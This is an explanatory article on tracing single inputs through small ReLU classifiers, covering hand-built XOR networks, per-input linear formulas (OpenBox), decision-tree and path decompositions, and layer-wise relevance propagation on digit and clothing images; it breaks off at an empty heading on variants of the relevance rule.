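# Tracing Single Inputs Through Small Neural Network Classifiers

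## What a small feedforward classifier computes and what a trace records

A feedforward classifier is a neural network that assigns inputs to classes. It takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a small image, passes it through a few layers in one direction, and outputs a score for each class. The class with the highest score is the network's answer. Each layer consists of units, also called neurons, and each unit outputs one number, its activation. A trace is a stored record of every activation the network computes for a given input.

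A trace is easy to obtain, but it is only a list of numbers, so how it explains the classifier's answer is less obvious. Researchers have developed several ways to interpret traces and to test whether an interpretation is right. Small classifiers are good for demonstrating these methods because a person can follow all of the arithmetic.

### Units, layers and scores

A unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, and adds another number called the bias. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2024) work through a unit with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. For the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the products are 0.10, 0.18 and 0.09, and adding the bias gives a total of 0.87. The unit then applies a nonlinear function to this total. Jurafsky and Martin use the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and get an activation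 of 0.70. A more common choice today is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU would output 0.87 for this total. If the bias were −0.5, the total would be −0.13 and the ReLU would output 0.

In a fully connected network every unit in a layer receives the same inputs, so two lines are enough to write down the work of a whole layer:

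z = Wa + b

a = ReLU(z)

In the first line, a is the list of activations from the previous layer (or the input itself, for the first layer), W is a table of weights with one row per unit, b holds one bias per unit, and z is the resulting list of totals. The second line applies the ReLU to each total separately to give the layer's activations, which become a for the next layer.

The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers because the training examples specify what the output should be for each input, but not what these layers should do (Goodfellow et al., 2016, *Deep Feedforward Networks*). The learning algorithm determines that. Tracing is useful because nobody, including the people who trained the network, chose what its hidden units compute.

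The ReLU looks like a minor addition, but without some nonlinear function a network would gain nothing from having several layers. If the first layer computes W₁x + b₁ and the second applies its own weights and biases to the result, then

W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂),

which is just a single layer with different numbers in it.

The last layer of a classifier usually has no ReLU. Its totals, one per class, are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the logits 0.6, 1.1, −1.5, 1.2, 3.2 and −1.1 become the probabilities 0.055, 0.090, 0.0067, 0.10, 0.74 and 0.010. Softmax keeps the classes in the same order, so the logits are enough to identify the most probable class. The probabilities depend only on the differences between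 logits. The highest logit here exceeds the second highest by 2.0, which makes its class e², or about 7.4, times as probable, and adding the same amount to all six logits would change no probability. A unit that raises the logit for one class therefore doesn't necessarily make that class more probable, since it may raise the others just as much.

Training sets the weights and biases, typically by gradient descent, which adjusts them in small steps to reduce the network's errors on labelled examples. Tracing is done after training, when these are fixed and only the activations vary from input to input.

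### A network small enough to trace by hand

The exclusive-or function, XOR, outputs 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that no single unit can compute it, as Jurafsky and Martin recount. Suppose a unit outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero, and 0 otherwise. To get (0, 0) right, it needs a bias b that is zero or negative. To get (1, 0) and (0, 1) right, it needs w₁ + b and w₂ + b to both be above zero, so their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b, must be too. Because b is not positive, w₁ + w₂ + b is at least as large as that sum, so the unit wrongly outputs 1 for (1, 1). Goodfellow and colleagues fit a linear formula to the four cases by least squares, and the best fit outputs 0.5 for every input.

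Two hidden units are enough to solve the problem. Goodfellow and colleagues chose the following weights by hand:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

For the input (1, 1), both hidden units start from a weighted sum of 2, because each has a weight of 1 on both inputs. The first unit's bias of 0 leaves its sum at 2, and the second's bias of −1 lowers its sum to 1. Neither number is negative, so the ReLU changes nothing. The output unit computes 2 − 2 × 1 = 0, which is correct. The network has only one output, so it doesn't use a softmax. The table gives the traces for all four inputs, along with the second hidden unit's total before its ReLU.

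| x₁ | x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In words, h₁ counts how many of the inputs are 1, and h₂ detects the case in which both are. The output is the count, with a deduction of 2 when both inputs are 1. (In Jurafsky and Martin's version the output unit has a ReLU as well, which makes no difference for these four inputs because y is never negative.)

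The hidden units compute eight totals across the four inputs, and the ReLU changes only one of them, the −1 in the first row, which becomes 0. Without the ReLU, y would equal (x₁ + x₂) − 2(x₁ + x₂ − 1), or 2 − (x₁ + x₂). That formula is correct for three of the inputs but gives 2 instead of 0 for (0, 0).

The rows for (0, 1) and (1, 0) are also identical from h₁ onwards, so the hidden layer's output doesn't show which of the two inputs was 1. XOR doesn't require that information. Merging these cases makes the problem easy for the output unit, because a straight line in the plane of h₁ and h₂ can now separate the input pairs that should give 1 from those that should give 0.

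Goodfellow and colleagues warn that gradient descent could arrive at this solution but would usually not find such clean, whole-number weights. A trained network may get all four cases right with fractional weights and with hidden units that are hard to summarize in a phrase like "counts the ones".

### From two inputs to 784 pixels

MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits from 0 to 9, is the standard dataset for training small image classifiers. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, who made the set, divides it into 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. They built it from larger collections of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to Idiap's *The MNIST Database of Handwritten Digits*, they scaled each black-and-white digit to fit a 20-by-20-pixel box, which produced the grey levels, and then centred it by its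 centre of mass in a 28-by-28-pixel field.

A fully connected classifier receives such an image as a list of 784 numbers. Because the digits sit in the middle, the pixels near the border are nearly always blank. If a blank pixel has the value 0, its weights add nothing to any unit's total in a trace, however large they are.

Suppose a digit classifier has 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 100 units and ten outputs. The hidden layer has 784 × 100 weights and 100 biases, and the output layer has 100 × 10 weights and 10 biases, for a total of 79,510 parameters. The trace for one image has only 110 numbers, made up of 100 hidden activations and ten logits, and fits on a page. The traces for all 70,000 images contain 7.7 million numbers, which an ordinary computer can easily store.

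In the smallest networks, a researcher can also test every subset of units by running the network with only that subset working. A layer of n units has 2ⁿ subsets: four for the XOR network, 1,024 for ten units, more than a billion for 30, and about 10³⁰ for 100, which is too many for any computer to test. Recording every unit still takes little compute as networks grow, but testing every subset soon becomes impossible. Any claim about which units matter must then rest on a selection of tests or on a mathematical argument.

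### Mechanistic interpretability

This kind of research belongs to the field of mechanistic interpretability. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines the field as the study of a network's inner computations with the aim of translating them into algorithms that people can understand. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is stricter. It requires an analysis to examine the model's internals, not just its inputs and outputs, and to establish cause and effect by intervention, which means changing something inside the network and observing what happens. The survey is mainly about transformers, the architecture behind current language models, but neither requirement depends on the architecture. By this standard, a trace alone only describes the network, and it becomes part of a mechanistic analysis when it supplies a target for an intervention.

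The term is recent. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, credit it to Chris Olah, who first used it publicly in the Circuits thread, a series of articles that OpenAI researchers published between March 2020 and April 2021. At the time, saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to the output, were the dominant way to explain image classifiers. Scepticism about these maps was growing, and Olah wanted a name that would distinguish circuit analysis from them. A circuit here is a subset of a network's units and connections said to produce a given behaviour. An explicit definition followed in 2021, comparing the work to a programmer turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

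The meaning has loosened since then. Saphra and Wiegreffe find four uses of the label. The narrowest requires causal mechanisms, and the broadest covers any interpretability research in AI. The label is therefore a poor guide to what a study has established. Much of the relevant research also predates the label. Barez and colleagues count studies from the 1980s and 1990s as part of the field's history.

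Some researchers also hope to learn about large networks by studying small ones. This hope rests on the universality hypothesis, which Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe as the conjecture that similar features and circuits appear across different tasks and models. They treat it as unproven, so a finding about a digit classifier may not apply to other networks.

### Three questions about one input

Tracing an input through a network raises three questions: which units were active, which units contributed to the output, and what rule the network follows. Casual descriptions often confuse them. For example, a writer may point to a strongly active unit and conclude that the network "used" it. The three questions need different evidence, and the XOR network is simple enough to show why.

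A complete list of activations shows which units were active. For the input (0, 1), h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0, so the input's activation pattern has the first hidden unit on and the second off. The activation h₂ is also 0 for (0, 0), but the total z behind it is −1 for (0, 0) and exactly 0 for (0, 1), where any increase in x₁ would switch the unit on. A trace therefore has to record z as well as a to show how near a unit was to its threshold.

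The size of a hidden unit's activation is a poor guide to its contribution to the output. For (1, 1), h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 1, but their output weights are 1 and −2, so they add 2 and −2 to the output and cancel exactly. The activations alone don't determine these contributions. A second network with the same hidden layer but output weights of zero would have the same trace for (1, 1), with activations of 2 and 1 and an output of 0, even though neither hidden unit would contribute anything.

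One can calculate contributions to the XOR network's output directly from the weights, but it is not quite clear what "contribution" should mean. For (0, 1), h₂ is 0 and adds nothing to the sum, but the right answer depends on its being 0, since a value of 1 would have made the output −1. Whether h₂ contributed therefore depends on what value one compares it with. Researchers often make the comparison explicit through ablation, replacing a unit's activation with a fixed value or one taken from another run to see how the output changes. Contributions are harder to judge in networks with several hidden layers, because an early unit's effect has to pass through later ReLUs, any of which may be off.

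The rule a network follows concerns all of its inputs, so the trace of one input can hardly establish it. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish the question of why a model made a particular decision from the question of how it solves a general class of problems. One of their tests of understanding is whether knowledge of the mechanism allows a researcher to predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs. Here is another network that computes XOR:

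g₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

g₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y = g₁ + g₂

For the input (1, 0), this network has hidden activations of 1 and 0 and an output of 1, as does the network of Goodfellow and colleagues. It also gives the correct answer for the other three inputs. But its output depends on how far apart the two inputs are, while the earlier network's output depends only on their sum and is highest when the sum is 1. For the input (0.5, 0.5), the earlier network outputs 1 and this one outputs 0. The trace for (1, 0), which is the same in both networks, gives no grounds for predicting either number. Barez and colleagues raise the same problem for models in general, since two models can give the same output for every input while one relies on robust features and the other on brittle shortcuts.

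Traces for more inputs help a good deal. For (1, 1), the hidden activations are 2 and 1 in one XOR network and 0 and 0 in the other, which distinguishes the two networks. But somebody still has to propose a rule that explains the traces and test it on new cases. Sharkey and colleagues divide this work into decomposing the network into parts, describing what each part does, and validating the descriptions. They also doubt that single units are the right parts, because researchers have found many units that respond to several unrelated features. Each hidden unit in the hand-built XOR network has a single function that a person can name, but only because the designers chose the weights.

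## A clothing classifier rewritten as one linear formula per input

An activation pattern lists which hidden units are on and which are off for one input. In a ReLU network, the pattern and the weights together determine a single linear formula that gives the network's output for that input, even though the pattern leaves out the size of every activation. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, used this fact to build a method called OpenBox, which they tested on small classifiers of clothing images.

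The OpenBox paper describes the method's explanations as exact, meaning that the formula reproduces what the network does, and consistent, meaning that similar inputs get similar explanations. Exactness follows from algebra, but the explanations are only partly consistent.

### From a pattern to a formula

A ReLU either leaves a total unchanged, which is the same as multiplying it by 1, or replaces it with zero, which is the same as multiplying it by 0. For one particular input, the trace shows which multiplier each unit applies. Let D₁ be a table with the first hidden layer's multipliers along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, and let D₂ be the same for the second hidden layer. A network with two hidden layers then computes

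z₁ = W₁x + b₁

z₂ = W₂D₁z₁ + b₂

logits = W₃D₂z₂ + b₃

None of these lines contains a ReLU any more, so substituting each into the next gives

logits = (W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁)x + (W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃).

The first bracket is a table, K, with one row per class and one column per input value. The second is a list, c, with one constant per class. For this input, the network is the linear classifier Kx + c. Layers with no ReLU between them always collapse into one layer, and that happens here once the off units are removed.

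Knauth (2020), in *The Self-Simplifying Machine*, gives an example small enough to work through by hand. The network has two inputs, hidden layers of three and two units, and one output. For the input (2, 1), the first layer's totals are

3x₁ + 2x₂ + 2 = 10

−x₁ + x₂ − 1 = −2

x₁ − 1 = 1

so the first and third units are on and the second is off. The first unit of the next layer has weights 2, 1 and −5 and a bias of −2. With the second input to it at zero, its total is 2(3x₁ + 2x₂ + 2) − 5(x₁ − 1) − 2, which simplifies to x₁ + 4x₂ + 7, or 13. The other unit has weights 0, 7 and −4 and a bias of 1, so its total is −4(x₁ − 1) + 1, or −3, and it is off. The output unit subtracts 5 from what remains, which leaves

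output = x₁ + 4x₂ + 2 = 8.

The formula is correct for every input with this pattern, but not for others. At (1, 1), the network outputs 3 but the formula gives 7, because the third unit of the first layer has switched off and the second unit of the next layer has switched on.

The hand-built XOR network, with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and y = h₁ − 2h₂, has three such formulas.

| h₁ | h₂ | Inputs with this pattern | Formula |
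|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | y = 0 |
| on | off | 0 < x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | y = x₁ + x₂ |
| on | on | x₁ + x₂ > 1 | y = 2 − x₁ − x₂ |

Two units could have four on/off patterns, but no input can turn h₂ on while h₁ is off, because x₁ + x₂ would have to be both above 1 and at most 0.

A formula also contains information that the activations don't. The other XOR network's output depends on how far apart its inputs are. For the input (1, 0), it has the same activations as this network, but its formula is x₁ − x₂ instead of x₁ + x₂.

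### Why inputs with the same pattern form a convex region

The inputs that share a pattern form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. Each total in the first layer is a linear function of the input, so if it is positive at both ends of the line, it is positive all the way along, and the same holds if it is zero or negative at both ends. No first-layer unit switches, so the second layer's totals are also linear along the line. The same argument then applies to the second layer and each later one, so every input on the line shares the pattern.

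Each unit contributes one condition, either that its total is above zero or that it is not. Within a region, these conditions are all linear in the input, so the region has flat sides, like a polygon in two dimensions or a polyhedron in three. Chu and colleagues prove this for any activation function made of straight pieces.

Many of the conditions are redundant. In Knauth's example, the pattern for (2, 1) requires x₁ > 1 for the third unit of the first layer and x₁ ≥ 1.25 for the second unit of the next layer, and the second condition implies the first. OpenBox removes redundant conditions and uses the rest to explain why an input falls in its region. A complete explanation therefore includes both the formula and the conditions under which it applies.

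It was already well known in 2018 that networks of this kind are piecewise linear. OpenBox added a procedure for computing the pieces that a dataset uses and presenting them as explanations. It runs each training input through the network, notes the pattern, and computes K, c and the boundaries the first time each pattern appears. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of training inputs. If a new input has an unseen pattern, OpenBox can compute and add its formula when the input arrives.

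Chu and colleagues first ran the procedure on 20,000 points in a plane so they could plot the result. Their network had hidden layers of 4, 16 and 2 units. These units have about 4.2 million conceivable patterns, and 266 of them occurred among the points. The plotted regions were convex, consistent with the proof, and the curved-looking border between the two classes was a chain of straight segments, each from a different formula.

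### Boots, bags, coats and pullovers

Fashion-MNIST is a set of clothing images in the same 28-by-28 greyscale format as MNIST. Chu and colleagues trained one network to distinguish ankle boots from bags and another to distinguish coats from pullovers. Each network had 784 inputs, hidden layers of eight and two units, and two outputs. Each pair of classes had 8,000 training images and 6,000 test images.

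Ten hidden units have 1,024 conceivable on/off patterns. The boot and bag images produced 78 of them, and the coat and pullover images produced 23. Chu and colleagues attribute such low counts to the layered structure, in which the states of later units depend on those of earlier ones. The images are probably also alike enough to leave most patterns unused. If pixels could take any value, the eight units in the first layer alone, each with 784 inputs, could generally produce all 256 of their on/off combinations.

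The number of patterns is also a poor measure of how hard a task is. Boots and bags are so easy to distinguish that logistic regression, which fits a single linear formula to all the images, classified 99.7% of the test images correctly, compared with 99.9% for the network. Yet the network for boots and bags used over three times as many patterns as the network for coats and pullovers. On that harder pair, the network classified 86.8% of the 6,000 test images correctly, compared with 83.9% for logistic regression.

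To measure consistency, Chu and colleagues sampled 600 test images from each pair and compared each image's formula with that of its nearest neighbour, the image with the most similar pixel values. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of weights point in the same direction. The similarity was 1 for about half the images because they shared a region with their neighbours. The other images had neighbours in different regions, and OpenBox does not guarantee that different regions have similar formulas.

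In the XOR network, raising either input raises the output just below the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 and lowers it just above. The formulas for the two sides both give 1 on the line, so the output doesn't jump there even though the explanation for it reverses.

### The comparison with LIME

Chu and colleagues compared OpenBox with LIME, a popular method that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, records the classifier's prediction for each, and fits a simple model to those predictions. It works with any classifier because it does not need access to the weights, but the simple model only approximates the classifier.

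The comparison covered the same 600 images per pair, because LIME was too slow to process all the test images in 24 hours. OpenBox's predictions matched the network's on every image. LIME's predictions differed somewhat from the network's for boots and bags and greatly for coats and pullovers, and some could not be probabilities because they fell outside the range from 0 to 1. LIME's explanations were also less consistent between neighbouring images than OpenBox's.

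Because the algebra guarantees the perfect match, it is more a check on the code than a finding. A more informative experiment tested whether the explanations could identify pixels that mattered. Using a version of the network with constrained weights (described below), Chu and colleagues set the pixels with the largest weights to zero and measured how much the prediction changed. For the same number of altered pixels, OpenBox's choices changed the average prediction more than LIME's on both pairs, and they flipped more labels. The advantage was larger for boots and bags. Most predictions for that pair were close to 0 or 1, and Chu and colleagues argue that this gave LIME little information about how the output varied near an image.

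### What an exact formula leaves unexplained

The formula for a coat or a pullover is exact, but its 784 weights per class are hard to read. When plotted as images, the weights for boots and bags showed recognizable parts, such as the ankle and heel of the boot, but Chu and colleagues describe the network's weights for coats and pullovers as "cluttered". Logistic regression's weights for those two classes were clearer, showing the collar of the coat and the shoulders of the pullover, but it was less accurate because it lacked the extra detail that made the network's formula harder to understand.

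Reading the weights for one class alone can also be misleading, because the answer depends only on the difference between the two logits. A pixel with a large weight in both rows of K may have no influence on the answer.

The weights in K are also the gradient of the logits, the rate at which each logit changes as a pixel gets brighter. In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues proposed plotting the gradient of a class score as a saliency map. For a ReLU network, plotting the gradient of a logit produces the same picture as OpenBox does for that class. OpenBox also gives the constant and the boundaries of the region where the picture applies.

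Those boundaries can be very close to the input. For (0, 0), both units of the XOR network are off and the formula is y = 0, with no weight on either input. But (0, 0) lies on the edge of its region, so the slightest increase in x₁ or x₂ changes the output, which the formula alone doesn't show. Knauth calls a region trivial if a whole layer is off throughout it, since the output is then constant. The clothing networks have only two units in their second hidden layer, so a region is trivial whenever both are off, and every image in it gets the same answer.

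Multiplying the layers together also hides what each unit does. For (1, 1), the formula 2 − x₁ − x₂ doesn't show that one hidden unit counts the ones and the other detects that both inputs are 1. Many networks with different hidden units have the same formula at that point. OpenBox's boundary conditions help a little, because they express each hidden unit's total as a weighted sum of pixels, whose weights a person can view as an image. That person still has to decide what the image depicts and check whether the unit responds to it.

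### Non-negative and sparse weights

To reduce clutter, Chu and colleagues trained the networks under constraints that Chorowski and Zurada had proposed in 2015. These constraints keep weights from being negative and push many of them to zero. Without negative weights, a bright pixel can raise a unit's input but not lower it. The table compares the results.

| | Boots and bags | Coats and pullovers |
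|---|---|---|
| Patterns used, ordinary network | 78 | 23 |
| Patterns used, constrained network | 3 | 18 |
| Test accuracy, ordinary network | 0.999 | 0.868 |
| Test accuracy, constrained network | 0.999 | 0.867 |
| Test accuracy, logistic regression | 0.997 | 0.839 |

The constraints barely reduced accuracy, and they made the weights clearer: the coat weights highlighted the collar and breast, and the pullover weights highlighted the shoulders. Chu and colleagues used these weights to examine mistakes. The constrained network had labelled one coat a pullover with high probability, apparently because a scattered pattern on the cloth matched more of the pullover weights. It also mistook a pullover with a white collar and breast for a coat. These are individual examples, but they show how a readable formula can suggest a cause for an error. They do not explain the original network's errors,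 because the constrained network has different weights.

The constrained networks also used a single formula for nearly all the images. For boots and bags, 7,988 of the 8,000 training images fell in one region, nine boots fell in a second, and three bags in a third. For coats and pullovers, the largest region held 7,874 images, or 98.4%. Chu and colleagues liken this to a "divide and conquer" strategy, in which the network sets aside a few difficult images so that a linear formula can separate the rest more easily. In support, they note that the formula for the largest region correctly classified 89.4% of its images, while logistic regression under the same constraints achieved at most 78.2% on the full training set.

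That comparison favours the network, which has two sets of non-negative weights, one for each class. The two sets can count as evidence in opposite directions, but the weights in a logistic regression restricted to non-negative weights can't. Ordinary logistic regression is a fairer baseline, and it classified 84.7% of the training images correctly.

Even against this baseline, setting images aside explains little of the gain. The largest region's formula was right for about 7,040 images. Even if it were wrong for all 126 images outside the region, it would classify 88.0% of the training set correctly, 3.3 percentage points better than ordinary logistic regression, which is also a single linear formula. Logistic regression minimizes a loss based on probabilities, so it doesn't necessarily find the formula with the fewest errors. The network's hidden layers may have helped mainly by leading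 training to a better linear formula, and only slightly by allowing different formulas for different images.

### Dividing the formula into paths

Mestre, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *GLAI*, use the same mathematics to split each weight in the formula into contributions from paths. A path starts at an input, goes through one unit in each hidden layer and ends at an output. The path's weight is the product of the connection weights along it. If all its units are on, the path adds its weight times the input's value to the output; otherwise it adds nothing. Mestre and colleagues prove that the output is the sum of what all its paths add, if one treats each bias as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1.

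For (1, 1) in the XOR network, each input has a path of weight 1 through h₁ and a path of weight −2 through h₂. These weights sum to −1, the coefficient of each input in 2 − x₁ − x₂. The constant 2 is the bias of h₂, −1, times its output weight, −2. The paths therefore show the separate roles of the two hidden units, which can't be seen in the combined formula.

The drawback of paths is that there are so many of them. The clothing networks have 25,088 paths from pixels to outputs, compared with 1,568 weights in K. Each additional hidden layer multiplies the number of paths by its width, so a digit classifier with hidden layers of 256 and 128 units has about 257 million.

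Mestre and colleagues use paths to speed up training, not to explain networks. They train a small network briefly, freeze its activation patterns, discard the paths that contribute least, and then train the remaining path weights directly. Because the patterns no longer change, this last stage only involves fitting a linear model. Training was 1.92 times as fast on average across six experiments, although it was slower in one of them.

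Freezing the patterns early makes sense only if they settle before the weights do. In *Regime Change Hypothesis*, Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues (2026) prove that, for almost any weights and any input, a small enough change to the weights leaves the input's pattern unchanged. But training may change the weights by more than that, so the proof doesn't show that patterns settle early in practice. To find out whether they do, the researchers tracked 18 combinations of network and dataset. After every training batch, they recorded the average change in the weights and the fraction of units that had switched on or off for a fixed sample of inputs. They then rescaled both curves and compared how much change each showed over all of training.

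By this measure, the weights changed 3.85 times as much as the patterns on average. The patterns changed more than the weights in only one network, a fully connected one trained on MNIST with hidden layers of 256 and 128 units, where the ratio was 0.71. Pérez-Corral and colleagues attribute this to large fluctuations in the patterns during the first batches. The ratios for the other three fully connected networks were only 1.05, 1.07 and 1.23, while transformers, with ratios of up to 12, raised the average considerably. The evidence that patterns settle first is therefore weak for small fully connected classifiers.

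### Decision trees and merged regions

A ReLU network's patterns can also be arranged as a decision tree, which classifies an input by a sequence of yes-or-no questions. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) presents RENTT, an algorithm that converts a network into an exactly equivalent tree. Each level of the tree tests whether one hidden unit is on, and each leaf holds the linear formula for the resulting pattern. The tree for the XOR network first tests whether x₁ + x₂ is above 0. If so, it tests whether x₁ + x₂ is above 1, and the result selects one of the two remaining formulas.

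A full tree for a clothing network with ten hidden units would have 1,024 leaves. RENTT, like OpenBox, builds only the branches that training examples reach. On three small tabular datasets, its running time grew roughly as the number of hidden units to the power 1.3 to 1.5. For an earlier exact algorithm, the power was about 19. Monke and colleagues estimate that a network with 10,000 hidden units would still need between 31 and 630 gigabytes of memory, and warn that image tasks may remain too large.

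Small decision trees are easy to follow because each question usually concerns one feature, such as whether a patient's temperature exceeds a threshold. In RENTT's trees, each question concerns a weighted sum of many features. Classifying an image with a tree for a clothing network would take up to ten questions, each involving as many as 784 pixels. Monke and colleagues concede that such trees may be too complex to understand, and they instead calculate each feature's importance from the formulas. They find that LIME and SHAP, another widely used method for scoring features, give different results from these exact calculations, and that the differences grow in more complex cases. They call their scores the ground truth, but the scores are exact for the meaning of "importance" they chose, and they note that the word has other reasonable meanings.

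OpenBox's explanations covered groups of images partly because its networks had only ten hidden units. In larger networks, nearly every input can have its own pattern, in which case a list of formulas is no shorter than a list of inputs. *REALM* (Cheng, Na and Li, 2026) deals with this by merging regions. It trains a simpler network, with one wide hidden layer, to imitate the original, then groups inputs whose patterns in this second network are similar and fits one linear model to each group. A separate linear model predicts which group an input belongs to, so people can see which features determine the grouping.

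For MNIST, the simpler network had 512 hidden units, and Cheng and colleagues merged its patterns into ten groups. The groups reflected writing style rather than the ten digits. For example, one contained strongly slanted 1s and another contained thin, upright 1s. Most of the system's ability to tell digits apart came from the linear models, and accuracy fell when Cheng and colleagues replaced each model with the proportions of the digits in its group. The combined system performed nearly as well as the original network.

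This approach is inexact in two ways, since the simpler network only imitates the original and each linear model only approximates the simpler network within its group. It also does little to shorten the formulas. In the largest MNIST group, the linear model used about 2,290 of its 2,304 features. These features were outputs of a learned filter layer rather than pixels, so understanding a weight would also require understanding the filter behind it.

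## Passing a digit classifier's score back through its units

The linear formula for one input gives every pixel a weight but doesn't show what each unit contributed. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) calculates those contributions one layer at a time. It first divides the score for one class among the units of the last hidden layer. It then divides each unit's portion among the units that feed it, and continues until it reaches the pixels. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced the method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* and tried it on handwritten digits, among other images.

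The relevance of a unit or pixel is the portion of the score it receives. Positive relevance counts as evidence for the class, and negative relevance as evidence against it. Colouring each pixel by its relevance produces a heatmap.

### The basic rule

Suppose unit j has relevance Rⱼ. Its total before the ReLU, zⱼ, is the sum of its bias bⱼ and a term aᵢwᵢⱼ for each unit i in the layer below, where aᵢ is that unit's activation and wᵢⱼ is the connecting weight. Under the basic rule, unit i receives the same fraction of Rⱼ as it supplied of zⱼ:

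relevance passed from j to i = (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

Unit i then adds up the relevance it receives from all the units in the layer above. The bias takes the fraction bⱼ/zⱼ, so the portions add up to Rⱼ and no relevance is lost between layers. Bach and colleagues call this conservation. They also show that conservation alone does not make an explanation sensible, because a rule can satisfy it while giving every pixel the same sign as the output, which prevents it from showing evidence both for and against a digit.

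The hand-built XOR network computes h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and y = h₁ − 2h₂. For the input (1, 1), h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 1, so they contribute +2 and −2 to the output, which is 0. Applying the rule directly would mean dividing 0 by 0. When the output is not 0, its relevance and its total are the same number and cancel, so each hidden unit's relevance equals its contribution. Extending this to an output of 0 gives h₁ a relevance of +2 and h₂ a relevance of −2.

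The total of h₁ is 1 + 1, so each input receives half of the +2. The total of h₂ is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the fraction is 1 for each input and −1 for the bias. Each input therefore receives −2 from h₂, and the bias receives +2.

| | Relevance | Passed to x₁ | Passed to x₂ | Passed to bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | +2 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| h₂ | −2 | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| Sum | 0 | −1 | −1 | +2 |

The bottom row contains the terms of the linear formula for this input, 2 − x₁ − x₂. The rows above it divide each term between the paths through h₁ and h₂.

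### Why the basic rule equals gradient times input

The match with the linear formula holds for every ReLU network. Under the basic rule, each unit's relevance is its activation times the gradient of the logit with respect to that activation.

At the output, relevance equals activation times gradient, because the relevance is the logit and the gradient is 1. Now suppose the same is true for every unit j in some layer, so that Rⱼ = aⱼgⱼ. If unit j is on, its activation aⱼ equals its total zⱼ, so Rⱼ/zⱼ = gⱼ and the rule passes aᵢwᵢⱼgⱼ down to unit i. If unit j is off, it has no relevance to pass. Unit i therefore receives aᵢ times the sum of wᵢⱼgⱼ over the units that are on, and by the chain rule that sum is gᵢ. The claim is then true for the layer below, and so on down to the pixels. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) gives this equivalence for any activation function made of straight pieces, provided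 that the biases are given their own share of the relevance.

A pixel's relevance is thus its value times its weight in the linear formula, and the biases' combined relevance is the formula's constant. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) recommends computing the basic rule this way because multiplying a gradient by an input involves no division. This also avoids the 0/0 in the XOR example.

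The two calculations differ for curved activation functions. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that LRP replaces the slope of the function with the ratio of its output to its input. For a ReLU that is on, both are 1. The hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, has a slope of about 0.01 at an input of 3, but a ratio of about 0.33. LRP therefore passes much more relevance through such a unit than the gradient calculation does.

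A drawback of multiplying by the input is that an input of 0 always gets a relevance of 0. For (1, 0), the XOR network gives x₁ a relevance of 1 and x₂ a relevance of 0, even though changing x₂ to 1 would change the output to 0. The relevances also depend on how the inputs are encoded. If −1 replaces 0 as the code for "off", and the weights and biases change so that the network computes the same function, the relevances become 0.5 for the first input, −0.5 for the second and 1 for the bias.

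### Evidence in handwritten digits

In their main digit experiments, Bach and colleagues gave background pixels a value of −1 and ink a value of 1, so that blank areas could count as evidence. Their networks had three hidden layers of 1,296 units each. The researchers shifted the training digits by up to four pixels and added noise to make the networks rely on shape rather than position. The longest-trained networks were 99.2% accurate.

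The resulting heatmaps are easy to read. For a 4, the blank space at the top is strong evidence for "4" and evidence against "9", since a 9 would have a stroke there to close the loop. For a 3, the middle stroke supports both "3" and "8", while the gaps on the left support "3" and count against "8". Networks with ReLUs and networks with hyperbolic tangents produced similar maps.

To check the maps, Bach and colleagues flipped pixels between ink and background. The score for the correct digit fell sharply when they started with the most relevant pixels, and slowly when they started with pixels whose relevance was near zero. Flipping the most relevant background pixels of a 3 made the network classify it as an 8.

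Part of this result follows from algebra. The test used a ReLU network with the basic rule, and flipping a pixel changed its value from x to −x. As long as no hidden unit switches on or off, the logit must fall by exactly twice the pixel's relevance. It is more informative that the ranking remained useful after many flips, when the activation pattern had presumably changed. However, heavily flipped digits look unlike anything in the training set, which may account for some of the fall.

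### Variants of the rule

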